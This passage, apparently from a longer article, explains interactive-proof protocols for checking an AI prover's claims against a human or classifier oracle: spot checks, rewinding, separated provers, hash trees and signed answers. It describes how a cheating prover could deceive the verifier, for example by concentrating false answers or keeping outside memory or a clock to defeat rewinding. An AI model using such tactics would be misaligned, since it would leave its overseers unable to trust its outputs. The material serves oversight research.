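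Take an oracle that squares numbers modulo 101, and a program that asks it about 3, 5 and 7 at steps 0, 1 and 2. Then G(i) = 3 + 2i, and the honest F(i) is (3 + 2i)², which gives 9, 25 and 49. A cheating prover wants the last answer to be 50. It can commit to

F′(i) = (3 + 2i)² + i(i − 1)/2,

which is still 9 and 25 at the first two steps but 50 at the third. F′ and F agree only at 0 and 1. If V picks u = 10, then G(10) is 23 and the oracle returns 23², or 24 modulo 101, while F′(10) is 69. One false answer out of three has made the polynomial wrong at 99 of the 101 places where V might look.

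No person can act as this oracle. Chen and colleagues suggest using a database such as the web instead, since any table of N bits has a polynomial that agrees with it. But the value of that polynomial at a random point depends on all N entries, so whoever answers V's single query must read the whole database, and V has to trust the answer.

### When one answer can change the result

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that, for arbitrary oracles, no single-prover protocol can save V most of the work on every computation. The theorem uses a random oracle, which answers each new question with fresh coin tosses and gives the same answer if the question is repeated. The result holds even if V only has to withstand cheating provers that run in polynomial time.

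The earlier program that outputs "yes" only if all 10,000 judgements are "yes" shows why. If 9,999 of them are "yes" and one is "no", a cheating prover has to lie about only that one. If V checks k answers at random, it finds the lie with probability k/10,000, so it needs 6,667 checks to succeed two times out of three. With a random oracle, the other answers contain no hint about where the lie is, whereas in a debate the opponent would point to it.

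### Spot checks

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the computation is robust. A program is ε-robust on an input if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose a program outputs "yes" if more than half of 10,000 judgements are "yes", and 4,000 of them are. The correct output is "no". Changing 1,000 answers can raise the count to at most 5,000, which is not more than half, so the program is 0.1-robust on this input. A prover must give at least 1,001 false answers to make V accept "yes".

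V then needs to establish only two things:

- The program outputs "yes" when it runs with the prover's answers. This claim doesn't involve the oracle, because the answers are now ordinary input, so V can use polynomials again.
- At most a tenth of the prover's answers are false. V tests this by putting randomly chosen questions to the oracle itself.

If more than a tenth of the judgements are false, 18 random checks miss all the false ones with probability at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, and 132 checks bring that below one in a million. The number of checks depends on the threshold fraction ε, here a tenth, and not on the length of the program, so a billion judgements would also take 132 checks.

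Robustness is a strong assumption, because the prover chooses which answers to falsify. Chen and colleagues argue that it is a natural one for human judgement, since people make mistakes and an output that depends on a few answers means little. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. This protects well against random mistakes but much less well against lies that a prover concentrates in one place, so it doesn't help with the program that needs 10,000 "yes" judgements. If 101 people answer each question, a cheating prover can reverse one judgement by falsifying 51 of the 1,010,000 answers, about one in 20,000. V would need around 36,000 checks to catch this with probability 5/6, more than three times the number of judgements in the original program.

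Programs that branch early are fragile too. Suppose the first judgement settles what counts as a flawed study, and all later questions depend on it. If the prover falsifies that answer and answers the later questions correctly, only one answer counts as wrong, however much the output changes. The obfuscated arguments from the previous section also fail the test. Alice's argument that 8,051 is prime has one false step in 88, which spot checks will usually miss, so removing the opponent doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

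An honest prover can also fail, because V rejects as soon as one checked answer differs from the oracle's. If the oracle is a person, the prover has to predict what that person will say, and a prover whose predictions are 99% accurate passes 132 checks only about 27% of the time. V could tolerate a few mismatches and take more samples, but the definition also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and people don't always do that. The debate about probabilities allows for such variation.

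### Holding the prover to its answers

Spot checks work only if the prover settles on all its answers before it learns which ones V will check. Otherwise it can answer the checked questions truthfully and use false answers in the rest of the proof. The prover can send the whole list first if there are 10,000 judgements, but with a billion, V would have to read a billion answers, which spot checks are meant to avoid.

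One of Chen and colleagues' protocols uses a checksum, a shorter string computed from the list such that no two different lists close to the true one have the same checksum. The prover sends it at the start and later proves that its answers are consistent with it. Two lists can be close to the true list and still differ from each other in many places, so the checksum must get longer as the permitted number of errors grows. If up to ρ errors are permitted, the checksum needs about 2ρ numbers, or about 200 million for a billion judgements and ε = 0.1.

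V can shorten the checksum by using a smaller ε, since a program that tolerates 10% of wrong answers also tolerates 1%, but V must then make more spot checks. If ℓ is the number of judgements, the checksum grows with εℓ and the number of checks with 1/ε. The two balance at ε = 1/√ℓ. For a billion judgements, both are then roughly 32,000, before multiplying by factors for the depth of the computation. This protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but people must answer far more than 132 questions.

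If later questions depend on earlier answers, V must also check that the prover asked the right questions. Chen and colleagues divide the questions into d levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels, and work back from the output one level at a time. The numbers of spot checks and rounds both grow in proportion to d.

### Rewinding the prover

Unlike the provers of classical theory, an AI system may run on a computer that V controls. V can then save a copy of the system's state, ask a question, restore the copy and ask a different question. Guan and colleagues based a protocol on this technique in October 2026. Barnes and Christiano had used a similar technique in debate, where a debater could question an earlier copy of its opponent, but the 2026 protocol has no opponent.

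The protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover runs the program and makes a record of every oracle answer and every intermediate value. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code and keeps the result in its own memory.
2. V saves the prover's state.
3. The prover proves that the program gives the claimed output with the recorded answers. Whenever V needs one symbol of the encoded record, it restores the saved state and asks for that symbol alone. V handles the longer messages that the prover computes later in the proof in the same way.
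4. V picks about 1.8/ε of the program's questions at random. With the prover's help, it recovers those questions and their recorded answers from the encoding.
5. V puts the same questions to the oracle and accepts if all the answers match and the rest of the proof holds.

After each restoration, the prover has no record of V's other questions, so its answer about place 5,210 can't depend on whether V has already asked about place 37. The answers it would give for every place form a fixed list, even though V never reads the whole list, so a cheating prover can do no better than one that writes all its answers down in advance.

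The error-correcting code lets V get by with few questions, because it spreads a false value at a single gate over many places.

V can go wrong in three ways. It may accept a record that isn't close to any valid one, recover the wrong symbols from a valid one, or miss all the false oracle answers. Guan and colleagues keep the first two probabilities below 1/12 each and the third below 1/6, so V accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3. V can restore the prover to its initial state and repeat the protocol with fresh coins, and thirteen runs bring that probability below one in a million.

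The honest prover's time grows in proportion to the size of the program. V has to read the program once in advance, but can reuse that preparation for any number of inputs. V's time per input then grows only with the lengths of the input and output and with 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The proof needs no cryptography and is sound even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

Soundness fails if the prover has any memory that V doesn't restore. A prover that can write to an outside file could record which questions V has already asked. It could then give false answers while V checks the computation and true ones while V consults the oracle. A prover with access to a clock might also be able to work out how many questions had come before.

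This condition is still easier to check than debate's conditions. Debate needs a prover that tries to win and can find the winning moves, and nobody can confirm this by inspecting a computer. Engineers can at least inspect which files, networks and clocks a program can reach. The condition suits a model on a sealed machine much better than an agent that needs the internet.

### A test on handwritten digits

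Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on a task based on the MNIST debate experiment of 2018. Their oracle was a classifier like the judge in that experiment. The program ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether it labelled more than half of them as a particular digit. They tested the program on 50 images, with between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ views of each.

| views of the image | V's oracle queries (median) | V's time, relative to running the program | prover's time, relative to running the program |
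|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| about 1 million | 76 | 4 times | 65 times |
| about 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of queries hardly changes, because the median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. At ε = 0.31, each check misses the false answers with probability 0.69, so the chance that all 77 checks miss them is about one in two trillion.

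V took less time than running the program only from around seven million views. This comparison is unfair to the protocol, because Guan and colleagues had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query only required looking up an answer in a table. If a person needed a minute to give each answer, V's 80 queries would take 80 minutes, while the 67 million queries would take more than a century.

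The experiment doesn't yet show that the protocol is useful. Guan and colleagues point out that V could have estimated the majority from about as many random views without a prover. They also selected images on which the 256-view program was at least 0.125-robust. The protocol becomes necessary when a program processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and they didn't test such programs. They also didn't count the time for saving and restoring the prover. V restores the prover before every question, and with a large model, each restoration copies the model's state.

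### Provers that cannot communicate

Rewinding restricts what a cheating prover can remember. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson had introduced a related restriction in 1988, by letting V question two provers that can't communicate with each other. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, both may lie, and they could be two copies of the same AI model.

V can use the second prover to check the first prover's answers. V runs the whole protocol with the first prover, then picks one of the questions it asked at random and asks the second prover the same question. The second prover sees only that question, so its answer can't depend on the others. If the first prover adapted its answers to V's earlier questions, the two provers are likely to disagree on at least one question.

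V compares only one answer, so it may miss the disagreement. Guan and colleagues show that a rewinding protocol with q questions and error e turns into a two-prover protocol with error at most

1 − (1 − e)/q.

With 100 questions and an error of 1/3, this bound is about 99.3%, and V would have to repeat the protocol 165 times to bring it back to 1/3. The reverse conversion adds no overhead, because one prover that V keeps rewinding can play both parts.

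Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that protocols with several separated provers decide exactly the problems in NEXP, written MIP = NEXP. V can check the exponentially long certificate for such a problem by asking the provers about a few places in a suitable encoding of it. Because NEXP is provably larger than NP, it is proved, and not just believed, that separated provers can convince V of some claims that have no short certificates.

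This proof also uses arithmetisation, and MIP = NEXP doesn't relativise, though some weaker results do. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves that separated provers can convince V of the answer to any problem that quantum computers solve in polynomial time, whatever ordinary oracle everyone can query. Whether one prover can do the same for every oracle remains open.

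### Provers that cannot break cryptography

Another way to keep a prover from changing its answers is to assume that it can't break a cryptographic hash function. In 1992 Kilian used this assumption to let V check a long proof while reading very little of it. Complexity theorists call such a protocol an argument, to distinguish it from a proof, which is sound against every prover.

The prover hashes its answers in neighbouring pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. It sends V only this last hash, typically 32 bytes long. To reveal an answer later, it sends the answer and the neighbouring hash at each level, and V recomputes the last hash from them. For a billion answers there are 30 levels, so 132 spot checks need about 127 kilobytes of hashes. To change an answer afterwards, the prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

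For robust programs, Chen and colleagues use this method instead of checksums. The table below compares their protocols with rewinding for a program that takes an input of length n, makes ℓ oracle queries in d levels, and outputs one bit. D is the circuit depth, and the table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| protocol | V's oracle queries | V's time | cheating provers it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
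| checksums | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | all |
| hash tree | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | those limited to polynomial time |
| rewinding | 1/ε | 1/ε + n, after reading the program once | all those without outside memory |
| low-degree oracle | 1 | n | those limited to polynomial time |

Cryptography is also the basis of SNARGs, written proofs that blockchains use and anyone can check without a conversation. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a fast SNARG for a batch of hash computations, and replaced its cryptography with rewinding. The honest prover became 1.8 to 2.1 times faster because it no longer had to hash its messages and the proof could use a weaker security setting. The weaker setting is enough because a cheater in a live conversation has only one attempt, and V sees it if it fails, whereas a cheater working alone on a SNARG can keep trying until the numbers derived from the hash let a false claim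 pass.

The main objection to arguments as a tool for overseeing AI is that their soundness depends on what the prover can't do. Guan and colleagues cite the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a later algorithm that builds on it to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in less than exponential time. Much deployed cryptography relies on that problem. The algorithm doesn't make the problem easy in practice, and hash functions don't depend on it.

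On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the newer US post-quantum standards are not affected. Those standards rely on hash functions and on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The arguments of Chen and colleagues rely on the same two kinds of assumptions, so the announcement gives no specific reason to think anyone can break them. But it strengthens the case for using proofs where they are practical, because a prover that broke an argument's cryptography could get V to accept false claims.

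### Keeping the evidence secret

Sometimes V shouldn't see the evidence. An employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights, but has no right to the medical records. For ordinary computations, zero-knowledge proofs solve this problem, since V learns only that the claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that such proofs don't exist in general when the computation consults an oracle, such as a physician's opinion of the records, even if V may run for as long as the computation.

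Their proof uses a table with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, which a random oracle fills with 0s and 1s. Each row has an m-bit label. The prover claims that some row contains only 0s, and the secret is that row's label. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends that all its entries are 0, and otherwise runs the honest prover's program. Its messages are the same as in a genuine proof, so V can detect the fraud only by looking up an entry in that row. A V that reliably rejects the cheat must therefore often look up an entry in the all-0 row during genuine proofs. To do that, V has to name the row, so it must know the secret. In the same way, a buyer who wants a laboratory to test a secret drug molecule has to submit the molecule.

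Debate doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest one knows it, the same kind of argument shows that the opponent or V will sometimes learn it.

Chiesa and colleagues found a way around this if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. If the physician signs each question together with its answer, checking the signature is an ordinary computation that doesn't involve the oracle. The prover can then show in zero knowledge that it holds correctly signed answers that support the conclusion. V's work can also be small. The protocol requires secure cryptography and an honest signer who keeps the key private, but no opponent or robustness.

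However, signatures don't reduce human work. In the other protocols, the prover can predict most of the human answers, and people answer only the questions that V checks. A prover can't predict a signature, so if a program needs 10,000 judgements, people have to make and sign all 10,000. That is no extra burden for a physician or a laboratory that would have done the work anyway, but it means that signed human answers can't save human effort in training an AI system.
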